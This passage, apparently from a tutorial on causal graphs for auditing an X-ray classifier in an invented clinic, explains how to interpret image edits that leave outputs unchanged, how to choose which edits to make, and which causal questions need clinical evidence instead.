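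An edit that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret. In the invented clinic, nodules o→ Ŷ was the only possible-cause edge into the output. Removing the nodules from finished X-rays would not change any verdicts, which suggests that the edge should be nodules ↔ Ŷ. But nodules might also have caused scarring that nobody recorded, and the classifier might respond to the scars. Editing out the nodules would then leave the scars in the image, so the output would stay the same even though nodules were an indirect cause. The arrowhead at nodules is justified only if the analyst can rule out such routes. For an auditor who wants to know only whether the classifier responds to the nodules in the image, the edit is enough to show that it does not.

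The graph also helps an auditor decide which edits to make. An auditor can start with the features that have a circle at their own end of an edge into Ŷ, since it isn't clear from the records whether those features cause the output. For a double-headed edge, such as the one between the heart's outline and the output, covering other parts of the image one at a time would be more useful. Covering the corner that contains the scanner's marker would change the output and reveal the missing cause.

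The auditor cannot resolve some circles by editing images. For example, whether heart failure produces the fluid is a question about patients, so the auditor would need medical knowledge or a clinical study to answer it.
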